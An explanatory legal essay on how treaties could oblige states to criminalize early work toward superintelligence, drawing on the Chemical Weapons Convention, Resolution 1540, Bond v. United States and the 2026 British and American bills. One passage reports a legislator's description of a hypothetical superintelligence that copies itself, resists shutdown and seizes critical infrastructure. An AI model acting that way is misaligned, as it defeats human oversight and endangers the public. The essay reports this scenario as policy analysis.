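# Treaty duties to criminalize early steps toward superintelligence, and jurisdiction across borders

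## How a treaty between states reaches a private laboratory

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, as far as outsiders can tell, and since late 2025 a research institute, a campaign group and legislators in two countries have drafted texts to prevent anyone from doing so. All of them ultimately want an international agreement. A treaty binds the states that agree to it, known as states parties, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the most capable models. A company cannot join a treaty of this kind, and a treaty by itself rarely creates an offense that a prosecutor can charge a company with.

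Treaties usually reach private actors, such as aircraft hijackers and makers of poison gas, by having each state promise to make the conduct a crime under its own law. The two obvious models for AI come from weapons control. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires its parties to pass such laws, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 places a comparable duty on every state. This approach would be harder to apply to superintelligence, because a treaty's supporters want to punish steps toward something that does not exist yet and that no two drafts define in the same way.

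### From a promise to an offence

A treaty reaches a private defendant in two steps. First, a state promises other states that it will prohibit certain conduct. Then its legislature passes a statute that defines the offence, including whom it covers, what act and state of mind a prosecutor must prove, and how long a sentence a court may impose. Prosecutors charge defendants under this statute, rather than under the treaty that led to it.

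According to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII means that states must first adopt laws that stop individuals and companies from doing what the Convention prohibits, such as making or using chemical weapons. If a chemist in Lyon makes sarin in a garage, a French court tries him under a French statute.

A state that joins the treaty cannot safely rely on it to prosecute anyone without also passing a domestic criminal law. In most legal systems, a court may punish only conduct that the law already defined as a crime when it took place, and a treaty seldom has the detail of a criminal statute and does not set the punishment. In Britain, a treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament legislates. The US Constitution makes treaties part of the law of the land, but in practice American prosecutors still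 need an act of Congress before they can charge anyone.

Suppose a state ratifies a superintelligence treaty but its parliament passes no law to implement it. The state has breached its duty to the other parties, who may protest or retaliate, but a laboratory there commits no crime by doing the work the treaty requires states to criminalize.

Legislatures also have considerable latitude in how they implement a treaty, so two states can both comply and still define the offences more or less broadly. The OPCW notes that the work a state must do may be very small or quite extensive, depending on its constitution, existing laws and chemical industry. Differences in scope matter more for AI than for chemicals, since a company can rent computing power in another country far more easily than it can move a chemical plant there.

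### Three designs

Some treaties bind states without requiring them to make private conduct a crime. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, and the nuclear powers promise not to hand them over. No article requires a government to prosecute anyone. An engineer who sells centrifuge drawings abroad may break his own country's export law, but the treaty does not explicitly require his country to have one. This design is tolerable when only a state can build what the treaty restricts, but it is a poor fit for things that a company can build.

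In a suppression treaty, states promise one another to punish certain private conduct in their own courts. The standard example is the Hague hijacking convention of 1970, whose parties agreed to make the seizure of an aircraft punishable by severe penalties. Most hijackers were private actors, and governments could not be confident that a hijacker who landed in another country would face trial there. The convention addressed this problem through national statutes and courts.

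The most ambitious design tries individuals in an international court. The Rome Statute of 1998 created the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression when national courts are unwilling or unable to do so. The treaty itself defines these crimes, so the court can convict a person without relying on any national statute.

Real treaties mix these designs. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to give up their own arsenals and to pass laws against private ones. The best-known draft treaty on superintelligence also covers both states and private actors. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards the technology as a likely cause of human extinction. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a signatory may not develop superintelligence itself or let others in its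 jurisdiction work toward it, and it must create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the limits on research.

A promise to "not permit" an activity is weaker than a promise to punish it. A government could keep the first promise through licences, inspections and data centre closures, without ever putting anyone on trial. A duty to criminalize the activity would remove that option.

### Punishing what comes before

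Preparatory conduct means steps people take to bring about a prohibited result. For superintelligence, these could be buying chips, testing a new training method or starting a very large training run. An inchoate offence is a crime that is complete before the harm occurs. For example, a gunman who fires and misses is guilty of attempt although nobody is hurt. Conspiracy is complete even earlier, when people agree to commit a crime, though some legal systems also require one of them to act on the agreement.

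English attempt law mostly does not cover preparation. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, the accused must have done something "more than merely preparatory". Many American codes draw the line earlier, at a "substantial step" toward the crime. A treaty that only required states to punish attempts would therefore cover different conduct in London and in Chicago.

A legislature that wants to be sure of criminalizing preparation has to make it a separate offence. The British Parliament did this in the Terrorism Act 2006, which allows a life sentence for any conduct in preparation for an act of terrorism, provided the person intended the act. A ban on early AI work would need similar offences. A laboratory that has filled a building with chips and begun a training run has probably not attempted to build superintelligence as English law defines an attempt, because neither the laboratory nor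 the court can tell how close the run will come to producing it.

One reason to criminalize early steps is that prosecution after the event may be impossible. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the British bill, told Parliament that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system under human control. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports his description of an entity able to copy itself, resist shutdown and seize critical infrastructure. MIRI goes further and considers catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. On either view, a law that punished only the finished system would be nearly useless, because a developer who built an uncontrollable system would face no functioning court, and one who expected to control it would expect to be too powerful to prosecute.

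That argument depends on a premise that many people reject. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, mentions critics who regard talk of apocalypse as another form of industry hype and would rather look at the technology's effects on ordinary people. If they are right, and a finished system would stay under control, the law can deal with it as it deals with other dangerous products, after somebody has made one. But given what is at stake, even a modest probability of catastrophe would be enough to support acting early. The dispute is then about how much lawful research to give up for how large a reduction in risk, and none of the drafts gives a number for that.

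The other reason is that nobody can point to the step that will produce superintelligence, so nobody would know when to apply a law that covered only that step. MIRI would prohibit any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of the computation used in training. By its own account, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount as of 2025, and none of those was a superintelligence. MIRI sets the threshold low as a safety margin and adds limits on research, because better algorithms and better chips keep reducing the computation that a dangerous model would need.

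People disagree about how to classify a model even after it is finished. OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September 2026, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, a level roughly equal to human ability and short of superintelligence. If a developer is unsure how to classify a system it has already built and tested, a prosecutor has little hope of proving what a particular training run would have produced had it been completed.

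This same ignorance is also the best objection to early punishment. Criminal courts consider what the accused intended and whether she could have known that the act was forbidden. A researcher who makes a coding assistant somewhat better may not be thinking about superintelligence at all. Drafters can address this by punishing a measurable act, such as exceeding a training threshold, regardless of what it would have led to. They can also punish recklessness as well as intent, as the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft British law from the campaign group ControlAI, would do. Both methods would convict some people whose work would never have hurt anyone. Laws against possessing nerve gas do that too, but the harm nerve gas causes is well known. Here courts would be imprisoning people based on a forecast, so the legislature should define the forbidden act very precisely.

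### Making the law and making the arrest

A state that has created an offence still needs authority over the person who commits it. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's authority to apply its law to particular people or conduct. Enforcement jurisdiction is its authority to arrest, search or seize, which normally ends at its border.

Suppose Parliament made it a crime for British nationals to carry out a prohibited training run anywhere in the world, and a British engineer then did so from an office in Singapore. Britain could lawfully apply its law to her, since states may regulate their own nationals abroad. But British police could not enter the office, seize the servers or bring her back to Britain. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without some permission under international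 law. The police could wait for her to return to Britain, or Britain could ask Singapore to hand her over.

Singapore would very likely want to know whether what she did was also a crime there. Britain can pass a law about its own citizens without anyone's agreement, but it needs another government's help to catch them abroad. That help is easier to get when both countries have made the same conduct a crime, which a treaty can require them to do.

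### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

No superintelligence treaty is in force. In November 2025 the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, a research institute, published a model agreement of fifteen articles between the United States and China, which other countries would join later. MIRI does not expect governments to adopt it without smaller steps first, and suggests that the two powers begin by jointly promising not to use AI for such things as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

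In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders described it as a permanent ban on development and deployment, with up to 20 years in prison for people who violate it or attempt to (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, before it had a number (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). An Associated Press story said it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

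Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. The bill would make it a crime to develop superintelligence in Britain and would restrict the work leading up to it. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech proposing a new law. Pinsent Masons points out that bills of this kind very rarely pass, because they lack parliamentary time and government support.

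The government refused its support the same day. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers did not think a ban was the "right approach", though they were exploring narrower measures on national security risks. More than 70 MPs and peers then wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to change his mind, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), which gave the date of the bill's second reading as 13 November. On 30 November Burnham called for urgent international agreement, through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. But the guardrails listed in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) concern human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, and do not include a ban or a new crime.

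Both national bills would reverse the usual order by creating the offence first and then requiring each government to seek an international agreement. A state that did this would have finished much of its second step before negotiations began. It would also have bound its own companies while foreign rivals remained unrestricted. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause for that reason.

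Any serious treaty would need the United States and China, which have agreed to little in writing. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs at the summit. It also reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the phrase can refer to AI in general in American statements about these talks.

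President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that same week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Euronews' headline of 19 November, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), suggests that his position had not changed by the time he and Xi met again in Shenzhen. After that meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is one minister's spoken account, and it concerns military use of AI, not whether anyone may build superintelligence.

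## The Chemical Weapons Convention's duty to pass criminal laws

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, nearly every state in the world, and its duty to pass criminal laws takes up two short paragraphs of Article VII. Pearson and Sims (1999), in *Article X*, trace this duty to a 1985 working paper in which East Germany said that private chemical weapons work would become a crime everywhere only if every party set penalties for it. A January 1991 draft included the promise to enact penal legislation only in the clause about a state's nationals. The final text of 1993 requires penal legislation covering everyone on the state's territory, and a separate clause extends it to nationals abroad.

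### Article VII piece by piece

Paragraph 1 begins with a general promise that each state will adopt the measures it needs to carry out the Convention, "in accordance with its constitutional processes". The US Supreme Court later relied on that phrase to read an American chemical weapons law narrowly.

Subparagraph (a) contains the main duty. A state must prohibit "natural and legal persons" (people and organisations such as companies) from doing what the Convention forbids. The ban must apply regardless of nationality throughout the state's territory and in other places where international law gives it jurisdiction, such as a ship flying its flag. France must therefore apply its ban to a Brazilian chemist working in Lyon.

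The persons covered by these criminal laws should include government employees, whom a legislature can easily forget. Sims (2003), in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes the British government's 1995 public consultation on its bill. Campaigners wanted to prevent defence scientists from using government service as an excuse, and they won a clause applying the Act equally to public servants. Australia and Canada had already passed similar provisions. A superintelligence law would also need such a clause, since a defence ministry might want to run the forbidden project itself.

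Subparagraph (a) ends with the words "including enacting penal legislation with respect to such activity", so a state cannot comply through licensing and inspection alone. However, according to the OPCW's *Compliance with Article VII* (1998), penal legislation may involve either criminal or administrative sanctions. This flexibility helps countries such as Germany, where the law does not recognise corporate crime and the authorities fine companies through a separate system of regulatory offences. Negotiators who want a treaty to require prison sentences would therefore have to include that requirement in the text.

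Subparagraph (b) covers places that a state controls without necessarily having legal jurisdiction over them, such as territory its army occupies. The state must "not permit" prohibited activity there, but the clause does not mention penal legislation, so a government could comply by other means, such as sending soldiers to close a weapons workshop. Sims nevertheless considers this the most far-reaching promise in the article, because a state that has undertaken not to permit something must actively prevent it. MIRI's model agreement uses the same verb, so on Sims's reading a signatory that missed a prohibited training run through careless inspection would be in breach.

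Under paragraph 2, states must cooperate and give one another "the appropriate form of legal assistance", but the Convention does not specify which forms are appropriate. The OPCW suggested in 1998 that states might ask each other to find suspects, take testimony, search premises or extradite people. It also raised the possibility of a protocol with detailed procedures, but the parties have not adopted one. By contrast, the UN convention on terrorist bombings, which opened for signature the same year, has nine articles on such matters.

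Assistance also depends on how similar the national laws are. Pearson and Sims (1998), in *National Implementation Measures*, noticed that some states appeared to ban only the chemicals listed in the Convention's schedules, while others had copied its much broader definition of a chemical weapon. If a suspect used an unlisted poison, a court in a state with the narrower law might not recognise a crime and might refuse to help. Two states with different definitions of superintelligence would have the same problem.

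### The mirror technique

Article I of the Convention lists what states may never do, and Article VII(1)(a) requires each state to make the same acts crimes for everyone under its jurisdiction. The Convention contains no separate list of crimes for private persons.

Article I of the Convention forbids states to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to make military preparations to use them. States also may not use riot control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare, or help, encourage or induce anyone else to do what the Convention prohibits. The model law that OPCW officials prepared in 1996 copied much of this wording but changed the subject to "No person". The officials added "own" and "possess", which are not in Article I, so that courts could punish terrorists.

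This technique appeals to negotiators because they have to agree on the forbidden acts only once, and because a government cannot leave its companies free to do what it has promised not to do itself. Some of the wording fits private people badly, however. For example, the treaty bans using tear gas as a method of warfare, which hardly any civilian is in a position to do.

Copying the Convention's prohibitions into criminal law also leaves out its duties to act. A state must declare its chemical facilities and admit inspectors, but Article I contains no corresponding prohibition for a factory manager. According to the OPCW, some states therefore created further offences, such as refusing access to a site, disabling monitoring instruments or damaging inspectors' seals. Some prohibitions are also outside Article I. Article V forbids states to build chemical weapons factories, and the OPCW's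 *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010) treats building one as a crime.

Legislators can copy the Convention's verbs almost mechanically, but they also need to define a chemical weapon. The Convention does this largely by purpose. A toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. This test, known as the general purpose criterion, allows the law to cover poisons that nobody has invented yet. Sims argues that a national law without it does not fulfil Article VII.

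A purpose test would work less well for AI. A tonne of nerve agent has no plausible medical use, so the quantity is good evidence of the owner's intent. The size of a training run is much weaker evidence, since even the developers cannot be sure what it will produce. A superintelligence treaty could easily copy the convention's rule that states must criminalize for individuals what the treaty prohibits to states, but it would need to define the prohibited activity differently.

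### What the words leave open

Article VII does not specify what a defendant must have known or intended. The OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), a set of sample clauses for legislators, has only the placeholder "[level of intent]". Countries have set different standards. Under the American statute, the prosecution must prove that the defendant acted "knowingly". Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 puts more of the burden on the accused, who has a defence if he proves that he neither knew nor suspected that the object was a chemical weapon, and had no reason to suspect it.

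The difference would matter in an AI case. Suppose an engineer works on one component of a training run and her managers conceal the run's total size. She would probably go free under a law modelled on the American statute, but under one modelled on the British Act she might have to persuade a jury that nothing she saw should have made her suspicious.

States also choose their own penalties. The OPCW kit leaves the prison term and the fine blank, although the officials who circulated the 1996 model law advised making penalties severe enough to deter and noted that some states had provided for life imprisonment. Pearson and Sims show how widely penalties can differ under similar wording in the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain's Biological Weapons Act of 1974 allows life imprisonment, while Belgium's 1978 law set a term of eight days to one year. Pearson and Sims thought both countries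 had done what that treaty required.

They regard the variation in penalties as respect for national legal traditions, and it may have done little harm for biological weapons in the 1970s. But a company choosing where to put a forbidden project would almost certainly consider the difference between a one-year sentence and a life sentence. The terrorist bombings convention at least requires penalties that reflect the gravity of the crime. This standard is vague, but it rules out an eight-day sentence for mass murder.

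Attempts are the third gap. Article I covers helping and encouraging, but it does not mention attempting or conspiring. The OPCW kit adds both, and treats a person who attempts or conspires as having committed the offence. The US statute also names both, while Britain relies on its general law of attempt. A country with no such general law could comply with the text by copying Article I word for word and still be unable to punish someone who tried to make sarin and failed.

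### The Biological Weapons Convention's softer wording

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 covers a similar kind of weapon but, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, does not explicitly require penal legislation. Its Article IV requires each state to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development, production and possession of biological weapons on its territory and elsewhere under its jurisdiction or control. A state must therefore pass a criminal law only if it judges one necessary.

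Some states, including Britain and Belgium, did pass criminal laws. But after nearly 25 years, Pearson and Sims found considerable variation and thought it far from clear that every party had done what was necessary. Diplomats were then negotiating a protocol to strengthen the biological treaty, and Pearson and Sims wanted it to include the explicit wording of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The negotiators hesitated over the words about penal legislation. The draft of July 1998, which Pearson and Sims reproduce, had these words in two places, both in square brackets, which mark text that the parties have not agreed on. By April 1999 the words remained in only one place, still in brackets. The draft was also weaker on legal assistance. It provided that a state "may" assist another state that asks, whereas Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention uses "shall".

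Pearson and Sims defended the duty to pass criminal laws against the possible objection that it intrudes on sovereignty, arguing that the wording specified no penalty and left states free to decide the details. They also worried that people would compare the two treaties and conclude that biological weapons deserved the milder treatment, although biological weapons are probably the greater threat. Their most practical argument was that the OPCW can check each country against the duty and point out what is missing, because the chemical treaty states the duty plainly.

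The dispute over the wording seems to have ended before the negotiations did. *The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) compares the chairman's compromise of March 2001 with the previous draft and shows that the only bracketed words the chairman removed from the relevant clause were a cross-reference. No state ever had to apply the clause, because the talks failed that year when the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the whole draft (Dando and Whitby, 2025).

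*Achieving Effective Action on Universality and National Implementation* (Spence, 2005) reports that at a 2003 meeting the parties agreed only on the value of reviewing their laws, including penal ones, and updating them where necessary. In 2004 the Security Council imposed a binding duty on all states through Resolution 1540. Even so, a working group on the biological treaty was still discussing national measures in August 2025, according to CBW Events' *National implementation at WG6* (2025).

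### How many states have passed the laws

States have been slow to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention's explicit duty to pass criminal laws. In November 1998, more than 18 months after the treaty entered into force, only 40 of 119 parties had told the OPCW what laws they had passed. The OPCW's lawyers considered 26 of the texts they reviewed comprehensive enough to be effective. Five years later, the OPCW's *Report on National Implementation Measures* (2003) counted 51 of 153 parties whose laws covered all the key areas. By July 2012, the number had risen to 88, or 47 per cent of parties (OPCW, 2012).

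The organisation adopted new criteria in 2013, so later figures are not strictly comparable. It now looks for seven "initial measures", the minimum for a state without chemical weapons or any plants it must declare. They are:

- definitions that match the Convention
- controls on toxic and listed chemicals, including reports on trade in the listed ones
- prohibitions on the forbidden activities
- penalties
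- extension of the penal law to acts abroad
- a legal basis for detailed regulations
- a national authority to deal with the OPCW and other states

The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) gives the position on 31 July 2025.

| What states had reported | Number of the 193 parties |
|---|---|
| Some implementing legislation | 166 |
| Legislation covering all initial measures | 130 |
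| Full prohibition of the activities in Article I | 153 |
| Full penal sanctions for those activities | 150 |
| Penal law that applies abroad | 132, plus 9 in part |
| No legislation reported | 27 |

About three quarters of the parties report having the criminal law central to Article VII, and two thirds report having the full set of measures. The number with the full set rose from 107 in 2013 to 130 in 2025, or about two states a year. At that rate, the remaining 63 would take more than thirty years.

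These figures are also self-reported. The OPCW sends a questionnaire, reviews some of the laws and queries inconsistencies, but it does not audit every statute. When a government does not reply, officials generally carry over its earlier status. Kiribati and Niue, for example, count as fully compliant on the basis of information from 2010. Some governments reported less complete laws than in earlier years, and the OPCW thinks this is partly because they keep poor records. Only nine of the 27 states with no reported legislation answered the 2025 questionnaire, so a few may have laws the OPCW does not know about.

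Most of the gaps seem to come from neglect. The OPCW mentions competing priorities, elections, staff turnover and a shortage of people who can draft the laws. Of the 27 states, 25 have said they have a draft. The group includes Tuvalu and Tonga, which are unlikely places for a chemical weapons programme, but also Syria and Libya, which both had one.

For AI, the list of countries with complete laws is more encouraging than the total number. The United States, China, Britain, Japan and the United Arab Emirates all report complete laws, and countries like these have the money and electricity for very large data centres. A superintelligence treaty could do a lot of good while Tuvalu was still drafting its law, but the same delay in a country that was building data centres quickly would undermine it.

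Updating the law may be harder than passing it. In 2019, after a former Russian spy was poisoned in England with a Novichok nerve agent, the parties agreed to add new entries to Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled list of chemicals. The changes took effect in June 2020. Five years later, only 82 of the 193 parties had put them into national law or had legal systems that adopted them automatically, according to the OPCW. The general purpose criterion reduces the harm from this delay, since any law that includes it criminalizes making a nerve agent to kill people, even if the agent is unlisted. A fixed limit on computing power would have no such protection. If better algorithms forced the parties to lower the limit and half of them took more than five years to change their laws, developers in those countries could lawfully do dangerous work in the meantime.

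### *Bond v. United States*

A state can pass a complete law, and its courts can then narrow it. This happened in the United States in the case of Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania. Bond learned that her husband had made her close friend Myrlinda Haynes pregnant. She took an arsenic-based chemical from her employer and bought another chemical, potassium dichromate, online. Over several months in 2006 and 2007, she spread them on Haynes's car door, mailbox and doorknob. Haynes noticed the powder nearly every time, and her only injury was a minor thumb burn, which she rinsed with water.

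Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon and with stealing mail. The chemical weapon charge fitted the statute's wording, which copied the Convention's definition, because the chemicals were toxic and hurting a rival is not a peaceful purpose. Bond pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and the trial court sentenced her to six years in prison.

She argued that the Constitution leaves ordinary local crime to the states. The government answered that Congress may pass any law it needs to carry out a valid treaty. It had a strong precedent in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law protecting migratory birds because it implemented a treaty with Britain.

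In 2014 all nine justices agreed that Bond's chemical weapons conviction could not stand, but they disagreed about why. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, avoided the constitutional question. He held that courts should not assume Congress meant to take over local policing unless it says so clearly, and that nobody would normally call Bond's powder a chemical weapon. On the government's reading, he wrote, the statute would become a "massive federal anti-poisoning regime". He also pointed out that Article VII requires countries to implement the Convention in accordance with their constitutional processes, which in the United States include the division of power between the federal government and the states.

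Justice Antonin Scalia thought this reading was impossible because the definition plainly covered what Bond did. In his view, the Court should have held that Congress had no power to punish it. Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito also wanted to limit what the government can do through treaties. Scalia's reading fits the text better, since the definition has no exception for small quantities or domestic quarrels and the drafters made it broad on purpose. But Roberts was more persuasive about the treaty's purpose, because no foreign government was likely to complain that Pennsylvania would handle Bond's case as an assault.

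The United States kept its statute, and the OPCW still counts it as fully compliant. But the statute now covers less than its wording suggests, and prosecutors have to judge whether a poisoning is serious enough to fall under it. Other countries' courts could narrow the same crime in other ways, and Article VII would not prevent them.

A federal ban on very large training runs would probably not fail for the reason Bond's conviction did. Developers buy chips and sell services across state lines, so Congress could rely on its power over interstate commerce, an argument the government had given up in Bond's case. The danger is a definition so broad that it covers trivial conduct. If a statute against work toward superintelligence also covered a graduate student's paper on more efficient training, a judge would look for a way to interpret it narrowly, and free speech would be a good ground for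 doing so.

### The cases prosecutors have brought

The OPCW's yearly figures cover national laws but not trials. Prosecutions for chemical weapons offences appear to be rare, and several of the best known involve people acting alone. In Texas, William Krar pleaded guilty in 2003 to possessing a chemical weapon after investigators found materials for a cyanide bomb, and he received more than eleven years in prison. In Tennessee, a jury convicted Demetrius Van Crocker in 2006 of trying to acquire sarin from an undercover agent, and he received thirty years.

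British prosecutors had less success at first. Sims, writing in April 2003, cited charges brought under the Chemical Weapons Act after police reported finding traces of ricin, a plant poison, in a north London flat. Later tests found no ricin there. The jury convicted Kamel Bourgass of conspiring to cause a public nuisance and acquitted his four co-defendants. In 2010 Ian Davison, a white supremacist who had made ricin at home, pleaded guilty to producing a chemical weapon and was sentenced to ten years in prison.

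The closest parallel to a law against early steps is the case of Mohammed Ammer Ali. In 2015 he tried to buy ricin online from an undercover American federal agent, who sent him a harmless powder. A London jury convicted him of attempting to possess a chemical weapon, and the judge sentenced him to eight years in prison. Ali said he had been curious, and prosecutors did not need to prove that he planned to hurt anyone.

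Prosecutors have often charged larger chemical weapons crimes under other laws. After the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, Japanese prosecutors charged its leaders with murder. Japan didn't pass its chemical weapons law until the following month. In 2017 two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at a Malaysian airport. Malaysia had a chemical weapons statute, but prosecutors charged the women with murder. They later dropped the charge against one woman and accepted a plea to a lesser offence from the other. Britain used its Chemical Weapons Act, alongside charges of conspiracy to murder, against the Russians it accused of the 2018 Novichok attack in Salisbury. They have never stood trial, because Russia does not extradite its citizens.

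Suppliers of ingredients have also mostly faced other charges. The Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of a chemical for making mustard gas in the 1980s, before the Convention existed. Dutch courts convicted him of complicity in war crimes and ultimately sentenced him to sixteen and a half years in prison. In 2019 a court in Antwerp convicted three Belgian companies of export offences for shipping isopropanol, a common solvent and an ingredient of sarin, to Syria without the necessary licences. Proving that the companies lacked licences for what they shipped is much easier than proving that they meant to help make a weapon.

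So few convictions are little evidence of whether the laws deter people. There may be few because the laws do deter people from making chemical weapons, because hardly anyone wants to make them, or because some offenders are not caught. Nobody has a good count of the people who considered making such weapons and decided against it.

Krar, Crocker, Davison and Ali all went to prison although none of them had poisoned anyone, which shows that courts can apply these laws before anyone gets hurt. Supporters of a superintelligence ban want the same kind of result. But those four men had little money and no respectable explanation for what they were doing. An AI company would have excellent lawyers, a commercial product and expert witnesses to testify that its training run was safe.

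If a charge under the chemical weapons statute fails, prosecutors can usually charge murder, assault or export violations instead. A laboratory that exceeds a limit on computing power may have broken no other law, so a drafting mistake in the new offence could leave prosecutors with nothing to charge.

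## Resolution 1540 and lawmaking by the Security Council

Resolution 1540 binds every UN member, whereas a state that stays out of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as Egypt and North Korea have done, owes nothing under Article VII. The 15 members of the UN Security Council adopted the resolution on 28 April 2004 without asking any other country's parliament, and it required every UN member to pass laws against private work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A similar resolution on superintelligence would reach countries that might never join a treaty, but either the United States or China, whose companies lead the field, could veto it.

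### How fifteen states bind the rest

Countries that join the UN agree, under Article 25 of its Charter, to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives that duty priority over their other treaties. Chapter VII allows the Council to order measures once it has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. *United Nations Security Council Terrorism and the Rule of Law* cites the arms embargo that the Council imposed on apartheid South Africa in November 1977. A decision takes nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it, though an abstention does not count as a veto.

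The verbs in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* show which parts are binding. To bind states under Chapter VII, the Council "decides" that they must do something, as the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains. The resolution's first three paragraphs all use that word. Elsewhere the Council only "calls upon" states to act, for example by reporting within six months on the steps they have taken, so a government that never sent a report has probably not broken the law.

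The resolution removes the need for ratification, but prosecutors still need a national statute, as they do with a treaty.

The Council acted in 2004 because of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the exposure of A.Q. Khan, according to the Fourth Freedom Forum's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation and the United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*. Khan, a Pakistani scientist, had sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea through dealers and workshops in several countries. He confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. A new treaty requiring states to prosecute such dealers would have been slow. Diplomats had been working on a convention against nuclear terrorism since the late 1990s and did not finish it until 2005.

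In Resolution 1540, the Council found that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was itself a threat to international peace. It did not need to identify a particular plot or a country about to be attacked. This precedent supports the case for Council action against a danger that has not yet materialised.

### What the first three paragraphs require

Paragraph 1 bars states from giving "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, move or use these weapons. States can comply with this paragraph without passing any law.

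Paragraph 2 is the nearest equivalent to Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using the weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, taking part as an accomplice, assistance and financing. The resolution is stricter than the Convention on attempts and financing, but it does not mention conspiracy. The laws must apply whether or not the person is a terrorist, because the resolution mentions terrorist purposes "in particular" and does not limit the laws to them.

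Paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 requires states to adopt "appropriate effective laws" but never uses the word "criminal". By contrast, Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted after the September 11 attacks, explicitly required states to criminalize the financing of terrorism. Paragraph 2 is usually read as requiring criminal law anyway, and this is surely right for nuclear weapons. The paragraph covers attempts and accomplices, which are criminal law concepts, and a fine is not an effective response to someone building a nuclear weapon. The argument would be much weaker for AI, since a government could say that closing a data centre and fining its owner a billion dollars was both appropriate and effective.

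Paragraph 3 requires states to account for weapons-related materials, guard them, police their borders, and control exports, transit, brokering and the financing of trade. Penalties appear only in the clause on export controls, which allows "criminal or civil penalties". This choice makes sense because export offences range from smuggling centrifuges to paperwork errors.

The obvious AI counterpart to these materials would be advanced chips, and perhaps the files that contain a trained model. Resolution 1540 relies on existing treaties, other multilateral arrangements and national control lists to identify the materials it covers, and it only encourages states to draw up national lists. This worked fairly well for uranium and nerve agents, which international lists already covered. If an AI resolution relied on national lists, a country without one would have almost nothing to control.

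### Two companies and the definition of a non-state actor

Paragraphs 1 and 2 apply only to non-state actors, which a footnote defines as individuals or entities "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. This definition exempts contractors working lawfully for a state. The permanent members needed the exemption because all five have nuclear weapons and some employ private contractors to work on them. Without it, the resolution would have required the United States to outlaw the weapons work of Triad National Security, the company that runs Los Alamos, where American warheads are designed.

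The definition of a non-state actor depends on what a person is doing, not on who employs him. Khan ran a government laboratory, but if Pakistan never authorised his sales, as it claims, he was a non-state actor when he made them.

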